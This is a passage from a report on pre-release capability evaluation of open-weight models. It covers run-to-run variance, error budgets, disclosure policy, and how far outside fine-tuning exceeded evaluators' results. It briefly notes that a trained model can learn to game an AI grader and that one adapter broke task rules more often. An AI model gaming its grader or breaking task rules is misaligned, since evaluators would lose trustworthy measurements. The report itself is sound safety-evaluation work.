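To find the source of the variation, Sahu and Pandey trained on three separately collected batches of data with eight seeds each. On the job-site task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the seed for about 10%. They attribute about a third of the variance to differences that remain even when the data and seed are the same. In most of this training, the agent imitated a stronger model's corrections, and each test covered a single decision, so the size of the effect may be different for reinforcement learning on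 whole tasks. In *LODESTAR* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve a question-answering system, repeating a run with the same data and seed changed the average score by 0.1 points, while the standard deviation across three sets of training data was 0.5.

Rounding can make identical settings give different results. A computer rounds as it adds. If it keeps only three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. The order of the additions can therefore affect the total. A server processes several requests together, and the number of requests can change that order, so the model's output can depend on how busy the server is.

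For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". In an agent's rollout, a difference this small can change a command and everything after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's answers and accuracy, so a second team with different hardware should not expect identical rollouts.

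Rounding also causes the mismatch between generation and training software described earlier. When Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics problems without correcting for the mismatch, the reward collapsed partway through the run. Training went smoothly when the lab either corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs agree exactly.

Making runs repeat exactly slows generation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34%, and shows two reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-8B with identical curves. The software did not yet support mixture-of-experts models. Where it works, a second team can confirm that the published settings produced the published curve. An exact repeat can't show that the result was typical, because it reproduces the same random choices.

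Tasks change too, as software packages are updated and web pages disappear. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re repaired the faulty tasks they found in Terminal-Bench 2.0, some of which had broken because outside software had changed. Agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed. Such repairs would therefore have little effect on a comparison between models tested on the same version, but they might change whether a model reaches a fixed danger threshold. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that eight tasks had allowed too few computing resources for at least one valid solution to finish reliably. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the resources again, so a score means little without the version number.

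The server running the model can matter just as much. In one of Sahu and Pandey's early tests, an agent succeeded in all five attempts and then, with identical settings, failed in all five. The server had been reloading the model for every attempt, and the swings stopped once it kept the model in memory.

When another model does the grading, as in some of OpenAI's biology tests, its grading is another source of variation. Sahu and Pandey showed 16 screens to four models and asked whether the agent had finished its task. Each of the other three models agreed with the first on at least 14, but only two screens showed a finished task, and the smallest model missed both. High overall agreement can therefore hide failure on the cases that matter. An evaluator can keep a fixed set of human-graded answers and check the grading model against it before each measurement. A grader with open weights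 is easier to preserve, because the provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it. These steps don't prevent the trained model from learning to game the grader, so the separate checks described earlier are still needed.

### How large the differences are

Several recent studies have repeated their training. *DAGent* (2026) did so with an agent that searches for information, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) with a small model that AI agents were trying to improve.

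| Study | What the researchers trained | Runs compared | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion parameters, programming without tools | 3 | Up to about 0.5 points |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion, programming without tools | 3 | About 0.7–1.0 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8 billion, coding agent | 3 near-repeats | 0.8–1.0, on averages of several benchmarks |
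| *DAGent* | 8 billion, search agent | 3 | Below 1.6 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 4 billion, several subjects | 3 | Mostly 1–3, up to 6.9 |
| Sahu and Pandey | 35 billion, choosing where to click on a website | 5 | 26–35 |

Most of these figures are small and consistent with the margin of about two points that Khatri and colleagues found in 2025. But a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If it comes out at one point, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 6 points. *CRAX* (2026), which covers simulated control tasks rather than language models, gives two examples in which three runs gave similar results and the next 17 varied much more.

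A standard deviation can also be the wrong summary when runs tend either to work well or to fail almost completely, as they did on Sahu and Pandey's job-site task. A single run there had about a 30% chance of failing. If runs fail independently, the chance that three runs all fail is under 3%, so repetition mainly helps to avoid missing the skill altogether, rather than to refine an average.

Testing the same weights twice also gives different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues tested each of their agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between an agent's best and worst score ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points (*Identical Runs, Different Results*, 2026). They calculated that it takes about nine runs of the benchmark to detect a gain of two points and about 36 to detect a gain of one. Scores vary more on smaller benchmarks. When Raoof and colleagues tested one checkpoint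 twice, most scores moved by less than four points, but the score on a finance benchmark with only 50 tasks moved by about 11.

### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator can estimate the combined error from the number of held-out tasks *n*, the number of training runs *m*, the success rate *p*, and the standard deviation between runs *σ*:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + σ²/m )

The first term covers chance in the tasks, and the second covers chance in the training. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 30%, the first term alone gives a standard error of 6.5 points. If *σ* is 4 points, a cautious assumption for most of the studies above, the total standard error is 7.6 points with one training run and 6.8 with four.

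| Held-out tasks | One run | Four runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6 points | 6.8 points |
| 200 | 5.1 points | 3.8 points |
| 500 | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |

Quadrupling the tasks helps much more here than quadrupling the runs. Adding runs helps more when σ²/m is larger than p(1 − p)/n. With one run and these figures, the two terms are equal at 131 tasks, and beyond that another run helps more than a proportional increase in tasks. With only 50 tasks, adding runs is better if σ is above 6.5 points, as it was in Sahu and Pandey's hardest cases.

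The choice between another run and more tasks also depends on their prices. Another run of the worked example costs $75,000 and would reduce the error from 7.6 to 7.1 points. The same money would buy 75 shared tasks at $1,000 each, reducing the error to 5.7 points. Exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much, so $75,000 would buy about 17, reducing the error to 6.9 points. Even then, buying tasks reduces the error slightly more than another run would, but it doesn't protect against a run that fails outright.

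The formula slightly overestimates the error because it assumes that a trained model either always or never solves a given task. Some of the uncertainty comes from chance variation between attempts at the same task, which more attempts can average out. If this variation accounts for half of the first term, making four attempts per task with the weights from a single run reduces the error from 7.6 to 6.5 points without more training.

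These errors can change a decision. Suppose a developer considers a success rate of 40% dangerous, and the evaluator measures one run on 50 tasks. A model whose true rate is 40% would score 30% or less about one time in ten. With 200 tasks and four runs, that would happen less than one time in a hundred.

The gain from training is easier to measure than the score if the evaluator uses the same tasks before and after. In Raoof and colleagues' comparison, the model did better on 18 tasks after training and worse on one, a net gain of 17 tasks in 100. If each task counts as a single pass or fail, the standard error of that gain is about four points. It would have been about six points if each measurement had used a different set of 100 tasks.

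Variation between runs still affects the gain. If the standard deviation between runs is five points, an evaluator needs about 16 runs of each of two methods for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference (at the usual 5% significance level), and about 44 for a three-point difference. Few evaluators could afford either. An evaluator with only one or two runs can report that training probably did not add 20 points, but should not claim to have ruled out a gain of three.

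### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers need enough detail to judge whether the evaluator made a serious attempt, but some of the same details would help an attacker. The trained weights have the clearest reason to be kept secret, because an attacker who had them wouldn't need to do any of the training.

Training tasks are also valuable, since environments can cost as much as computing. A detailed recipe lets an attacker skip the pilot runs that failed, and it may work on other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues kept their weights private and described their methods only in general terms, judging that the benefit of sharing that much outweighed the risk.

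The case for keeping general methods secret is weaker, because so much is already public. Raoof and colleagues released their training data, models, settings and exact software versions, while acknowledging that agents can be misused. Readers also can't tell a careful test from a poor one if the methods are secret, and a developer under pressure to release a model has an incentive to keep a poor test private.

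A positive control on ordinary software tasks eases this conflict. The evaluator can publish the control's data, code, rollouts and final weights without revealing anything about biology or cyberattacks. If the dangerous run used the same pipeline, readers can judge the evaluator's competence from the control. A confidential reviewer can then check the parts that must stay private.

| Part of the record | In the public report | For the confidential reviewer |
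|---|---|---|
| Budget, software versions, number of runs, including failed ones | In full | In full |
| Scores before and after training, with errors | In full | In full |
| Learning curves, timeouts and share of mixed groups | In full | In full |
| Positive control | In full, with data and weights | In full |
| Training tasks in the dangerous domain | Number, source and general type | In full |
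| Settings and rewards for that domain | General description | In full |
| Rollouts | Counts of the main causes of failure | A random sample that the reviewer chooses |
| Held-out tasks | Number and general type | In full, on the evaluator's machines |
| Trained weights | A cryptographic hash | Supervised use, without a copy |

In its public statement, the reviewer should answer questions that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the run had stopped improving, whether the baseline was fair, and how close the score came to the developer's threshold. METR never saw OpenAI's biology thresholds, so it could not answer the last question. The contract can let the developer remove dangerous details, but it should not let the developer change the conclusions or hide that it removed something.

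Readers still have to trust the reviewer. A second reviewer from a different kind of institution would help, especially if one is a government institute and the other depends on neither the government nor the developer for money. The evaluator can also publish a hash of the complete private record on the day of the release decision. If someone questions the result years later, a new reviewer can check that nobody has altered the record since.

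## Whether evaluators reach what outsiders later reach

Before a model is released, evaluators can only estimate what outsiders will do with it, but they can check that estimate afterward. The shortfall is the best score outsiders later reach with the model, minus the score evaluators reached before release. A developer who knows the shortfalls of its earlier models can judge how large a safety margin to leave when a new model scores just below a danger threshold.

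### Measuring the shortfall

Let *e* be the evaluator's trained model, D(t) the set of models that outsiders have trained from the candidate within *t* months of release, and S the score on the held-out tasks:

Shortfall(t) = max_{d ∈ D(t)} S(d) − S(e)

The shortfall may be negative at three months, when outsiders have mostly had time for small runs. It can't fall after that, apart from measurement error, because every earlier model stays in D(t). By six months companies can finish larger projects, and by twelve months outsiders can use methods and environments that did not exist at release.

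Before release, the evaluator has to freeze the held-out tasks, the verifier, the scaffold and the time limits, and save its trained weights. Three, six and twelve months after release, it ranks the most promising outside models on the validation tasks and runs the best few on the held-out tasks. It also reruns its own model, since a change in hardware or software could otherwise look like progress.

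Evaluators' and outsiders' scores are comparable only if both are allowed the same number of attempts. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports three scores on SWE-bench Verified for the same trained model: 42.2% in a single attempt, 59% with extra computing at test time, and 71.0% when a task counts as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Comparing an evaluator's single-attempt score with an outsider's best-of-16 score would show the evaluator falling far short, even if both used identical weights.

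Scaffolds are harder to equalise, because outsiders often train a model for their own. The evaluator can run both models in both scaffolds, as in this invented example:

| | Evaluator's scaffold | Outsider's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's trained model | 40% | 47% |
| Outsider's trained model | 46% | 55% |

The outsider's complete system beats the evaluator's by 15 points. When both models run in the same scaffold, the outsider's leads by 6 points in one scaffold and 8 in the other, so better training explains about half the difference. The rest comes from the outsider's scaffold and how well the model fits it. The evaluator should report the 15-point gap as well as the same-scaffold gaps, because an attacker can use a better scaffold as easily as better weights.

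Some outsiders sell access to their models without publishing the weights. Testing such a model means sending the tasks to its owner's servers, so the evaluator should set aside a batch of tasks for this and use it only once.

Sorting the outside models by training budget also helps explain why some beat the evaluator's model. If a model trained within the budget the test assumed does better, the evaluator probably trained badly. If only much more expensive models do better, the training may have been fine but the assumed budget was too small.

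The measured shortfall is a lower bound, because people who train models for harm seldom publish them. A small shortfall at twelve months may also mean that outsiders lost interest and moved to a newer model, so the evaluator should report how many serious attempts it found.

None of the outside projects below has a matching test from before release. They show how much outsiders gained, but any shortfall in what evaluators reached can only be guessed.

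### Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor provides the strongest case. It took Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, continued pretraining it mostly on code, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning to make Composer 2, released in March 2026. It later built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. The scores for Composer 2.5 come from Cursor's *介绍 Composer 2.5*, and the others mostly from the *Composer 2 Technical Report*.

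| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0% | 61.3% | not reported |
| CursorBench v3.1, harder tasks | not reported | 52.2% | 63.2% |

If an evaluator had trained Kimi K2.5 before release and matched Composer 2 exactly, its result would have been 7.6 points below Composer 2.5 on Terminal-Bench and 6.1 points below on SWE-bench Multilingual, assuming that Cursor's scaffold had not changed. Even with that strong result, the evaluator would have missed about a third of the total gain on Terminal-Bench.

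Some of the total gain comes from fitting the model to the scaffold. Cursor trained Composer in its own scaffold, where the original Kimi K2.5 scored lower than Moonshot reports. Measured against Moonshot's figures, Composer 2.5's gain shrinks from 22.0 to 18.5 points on Terminal-Bench and from 14.7 to 6.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The gain in general ability from training probably lies between the two figures on each benchmark. Cursor's scaffold doesn't lower every score. GLM-5, another open-weight model, scored 3.4 points higher in it on Terminal-Bench than its developer reports, though 6.4 points lower on SWE-bench Multilingual. Running Composer in a neutral scaffold would show how much of its gain carries over.

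The gain isn't only greater reliability, since Composer 2's best result from several attempts rose along with its average.

Cursor attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute to its own additional training. The other 15% is presumably Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor used almost six times as much compute as Moonshot. At the same ratio, additional training of gpt-oss-120b would take about 12 million H100 hours, or $33 million at $2.74 an hour, compared with 27,300 hours for the run in the worked example.

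A company with that much computing power could arguably train a comparable model from scratch, and Cursor is now training a much larger one with SpaceXAI. A release test may therefore not need to match the budget behind Composer 2.5. But Cursor, like Prime Intellect, first chose to build on open weights.

Cursor also outsourced the most time-consuming part of reinforcement learning, generating rollouts. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other companies, generated them for Composer 2 on clusters in the United States and Europe, while Cursor ran the trainer. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor used Fireworks' hosted reinforcement learning and inference platform under an authorised commercial partnership. An outsider therefore doesn't need its own generation servers, even for a project of this size.

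### Two companies train gpt-oss-20b

OpenAI's test before release used gpt-oss-120b and concentrated on biology and security. Two later projects used the smaller gpt-oss-20b for ordinary work, so their scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. Their results are still relevant to OpenAI's view that more training would do little for the model's general ability as an agent. OpenAI had already trained both models extensively, and it reports that the smaller one solves 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified, almost as much as the larger one.

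A team at AfterQuery, a company that sells training data, raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.1% to 17.0%, using the same scaffold before and after (Spencer M., Michael E. and Carlos G., *How We Improved Terminal-Bench 2.0 Scores by Over 5x Using Tinker*). Imitating successful attempts brought the score to 13.5%, and about 30 steps of reinforcement learning added the rest. The team trained an adapter on Tinker, with 16 attempts per task, and gave partial credit for each test that passed. They do not report the cost.

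The released model started writing code before checking what was on the computer, guessed which tools were available, and made up an answer when it got stuck. After training, it usually listed the files and read the settings first, and changed its approach when something failed. The released model's habits resemble the ones that held back gpt-oss-120b in OpenAI's security test. In an earlier experiment, the team had rewarded the model for exploring on its first turn, and it learned to explore but ignored what it found. It explored usefully only when the reward depended on passing the tests.

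The starting score of 3.1% is suspiciously low for a model that does so well on SWE-bench Verified. The team limited each reply to 4,096 tokens and the whole history to about 32,000, which could easily cut off a model that reasons at length. Part of the gain therefore probably came from the model learning to work within these limits. Even so, a tester who relied on the untrained score would have badly underestimated what a small company could do with the model.

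Chroma (2026), a search database company, turned gpt-oss-20b into a search agent called Context-1. It generated more than 8,000 tasks automatically, trained the model on attempts by Kimi K2.5 and other large models, and then ran reinforcement learning. Progress levelled off after about 230 steps of 1,024 rollouts each, or about 236,000 in total. The share of tasks on which the agent returned a document containing the answer rose from 54% to 80%.

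Context-1 also beat the untrained gpt-oss-120b in all four of Chroma's subject areas. Chroma had not trained it on email, but its email score still rose from 0.75 to 0.92, so some of the skill carried over to a new subject. On financial documents, training raised the score from 0.42 to 0.64, and combining the results of four attempts raised it almost as much again, to 0.82.

The scaffold also affects the results. Chroma gave its agents a small memory and a tool for discarding documents, which the released gpt-oss had not been trained to use. Even GPT-5.2, a much stronger closed model, rose from 0.65 to 0.80 on financial documents when Chroma gave it more memory and removed the discarding tool. According to a copy of Context-1's documentation at FriendliAI, outsiders who download the model will not reproduce the published results without Chroma's scaffold, which was not yet public. An evaluator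 who used a standard scaffold to measure its shortfall against Context-1 could therefore miss most of the gain.

### When the starting model is already a strong agent

OpenAI expected that a model would improve only in narrow areas if it had already had extensive reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3.5 Super, which Nvidia built for agents and released on 15 October 2026, is a better test of this than gpt-oss-20b. By November, Mehta and Chen had results from five separate adapters, each trained through Tinker on a different kind of task (*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, 2026). They work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that they help.

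The table shows the adapters that matter most for agents. Mehta and Chen calculated the changes from unrounded scores.

| Adapter and benchmark | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software: SWE-bench Pro V2, training scaffold | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 |
| Software: Terminal-Bench 2.1, training scaffold | 63.9% | 70.3% | +6.3 |
| Software: Terminal-Bench 2.1, different scaffold | 65.8% | 67.4% | +1.6 |
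| Software: SWE-bench Verified, training scaffold | 73.3% | 72.8% | −0.5 |
| Tool use: AutomationBench office tasks | 14.8% | 27.5% | +12.7 |
| Documents: AutomationBench office tasks | 13.5% | 21.5% | +8.0 |

For software, these results largely support OpenAI's position. In the scaffold used for training, the model improved on SWE-bench Pro V2 and Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified. In a different scaffold, its gain on Terminal-Bench was too small to distinguish from chance. On held-out repositories from Surge's collection, it gained 8.6 points at the medium reasoning effort used in training but only 2.4 at full effort, so part of what it learned was apparently how to make better use of medium effort.

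In office work, by contrast, the tool-use adapter nearly doubled the score on AutomationBench, in a scaffold it had not trained in. Before training, the model opened neither the email inbox nor Slack in 74% of the tasks, although the relevant rule was often there. After training, that fell to 41%. The document adapter had learned to look things up in PDF files, and it also read the spreadsheets and messages on AutomationBench more often. However, it broke the tasks' rules in 40.0% of tasks, compared with 34.7% for the original model. Checking facts before acting is a habit that helps an agent in many kinds of task, and Nvidia's training had left plenty of room to improve it.

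Mehta and Chen's error margins also show that an evaluator needs many tasks to measure a shortfall. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 3.3 to 7.1 points on SWE-bench Pro V2, which has 635 tasks, and from 2.4 to 10.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89. A shortfall of three or four points would be hard to detect on the smaller benchmark, even with five attempts per task.

An earlier study from the same company found similar transfer at a small scale. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, a large open-weight model, on 1,000 customer-support tasks in one pass, with 16 rollouts per task. Its success rate on 150 held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also gained 7.4 points on an outside customer-service benchmark and 6.8 on Tool Decathlon, which uses long tasks in many programs. GLM 4.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, the same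 number as the model in the worked example. If its rollouts were about as long, all 16,000 would cost roughly $1,200 in GPU time. Having experts write the tasks would cost much more than that.

Reinforcement learning added little to some models that had already been trained well. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) describes two models that learn where to click on a screen. After supervised training, reinforcement learning on 10,000 samples raised the smaller model's average score from 66.4 to 68.4 and the larger model's from 69.2 to 70.5. Models first trained on other data gained more. Clicking in the right place is a much narrower skill than working alone, but the pattern supports OpenAI's reasoning that good earlier training leaves less to gain.

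The training method may affect whether a gain survives a change of scaffold. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning on a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. In an unfamiliar scaffold, the version trained by imitation produced a valid submission 17.7% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a gain will survive. Nemotron's software adapter also used it, and most of the adapter's gain on Terminal-Bench disappeared in a different scaffold.

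These cases support OpenAI's expectation for a modest training run on skills that the developer has already trained heavily, but not for skills that the developer neglected or for a company that spends as much as Cursor did. Kimi K2.5 was already a strong agent before Cursor trained it, and it still gained at least 18 points on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI could have been right about the effect of a million dollars of training on gpt-oss-120b but wrong about the effect of ten million.

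### Who has the advantage

Developers start with several things that outsiders lack. They have the original training software, already adjusted to the model, and the original data, which can keep the model from forgetting other skills during further training. Their staff know what they tried and what failed. A closed developer such as OpenAI can also use stronger private models to write tasks or supply examples.

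Earlier checkpoints may be more useful than they seem. Raoof and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a model more when the supervised training before it used fewer examples, and that the resulting agent beat one trained only by imitation. A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint of the candidate and train it differently, but outsiders usually get only the finished weights, unless the developer also publishes a base version.

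Outsiders, however, have more time than evaluators. OpenAI considered only proposals from METR that it could carry out in 14 business days, whereas Cursor could finish Composer 2, study its weaknesses and start again from the same weights. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added many more synthetic tasks and a new training method for correcting specific mistakes, such as calling a tool that does not exist. One bad call among hundreds has little effect in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the new method adds a hint at the point of the mistake and trains the model to act without the hint as it would have with it.

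*SEAL* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a newer method can add. Its method targets particular kinds of failure, such as changing something without checking it first. On tools the models had not trained with, ordinary reinforcement learning raised average scores by about one point, and SEAL's method raised them 2.2 to 4.3 times as much. These were small Qwen2.5 models with plenty of room to improve, but an evaluator who had used the ordinary method would have concluded that training hardly helped.

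Outsiders with a product also have private data that no evaluator can collect in advance. Cursor has its own engineers' coding sessions. It has also put versions of Composer into its product, used people's responses as a reward, and released improved versions several times a day. Evaluators can't do the same before release because the candidate has no public users yet.

The number of outsiders also matters, because they make different guesses about what a model lacks, and the evaluators' shortfall is measured only against the best outside result. AfterQuery worked on the command line and Chroma on search, and each greatly improved the same small model in its own speciality.

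A developer that makes a serious effort should be able to match most outside teams for the first few months. It is unlikely to match the best of them after a year, particularly in areas such as programming, where companies will pay for improvement. Biology and cyber-attacks probably attract less commercial training, although the office-work results show that training in one area can improve performance in another.

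### What might reduce the shortfall

The evidence is strongest for hiring several independent teams. In Raoof and colleagues' experiments, changing the source of the training tasks affected the score much more than repeating a run did. Four teams with different ideas will therefore usually find more than one team would by running its favourite method four times.

AI agents may soon make it easy to add teams. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), an AI agent has 12 hours on four GB300 processors to train GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, to work in a terminal. It gets 655 training tasks and 73 validation tasks, and the final score also counts 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the agent never sees. One attempt uses 48 GPU-hours, so a hundred would use 4,800, less than a fifth of the hours in the worked example, though on much faster processors. A developer could give each agent a different starting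 idea and have human researchers develop the few that work best. Outsiders can do the same after release, so a test that leaves out AI agents will look weaker every year.

A prize would let the developer pay only for the best result, but none of these projects came from a prize, so the evidence is indirect. A prize of $75,000 would only just cover the computing for one run of the worked example, so most teams would need another reason to enter. Data companies such as AfterQuery and Surge have one, because a good result advertises what they sell. The contest should use ordinary software tasks, since a prize for the most dangerous model would pay people to build one.

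A longer testing window helps less if the evaluator doesn't have tasks ready. Mehta and Chen published results for Nemotron within weeks of its release because Surge had already built the training tasks. A tester who spends 90 days writing environments could easily learn less than one who has 20 business days but starts with a thousand good environments. Extra time matters more for a large run, or for starting a second run after learning from the first, as Cursor did.

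Staged access could do more than any of these. Thinking Machines has proposed offering fine-tuning through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and recent projects show that hosted services can support serious work. AfterQuery and Surge trained their agents on Tinker, and Fireworks handled rollouts for a trillion-parameter model. If a developer opened a candidate to hosted training for three months, it could measure what outsiders achieved and consider the three-month shortfall before deciding whether to cancel the release.

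Three months is a long delay in a competitive market, and companies may not want to show the developer their best models or build products on weights that might never become public. People with bad intentions will avoid a service that checks who they are, so the developer would still have to do the dangerous part of the training itself, perhaps starting from the best harmless model that outsiders had produced.

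Repeating the test after release can improve the next release decision, though the released weights can't be recalled. The evaluator should retrain the original candidate with current methods as well as measure what outsiders have published, since outsiders may not have tried the domain of concern. Suppose the evaluator's scores for a developer's last three models were 4, 7 and 12 points below what was reached within twelve months of release, and the developer regards a success rate of 40% as dangerous. To allow for another 12-point shortfall, it would release the next model only if the evaluator's trained version scored below 28%. Three models are a small sample, and a margin from software tasks may be wrong for biology, but using this margin is better than assuming no shortfall.
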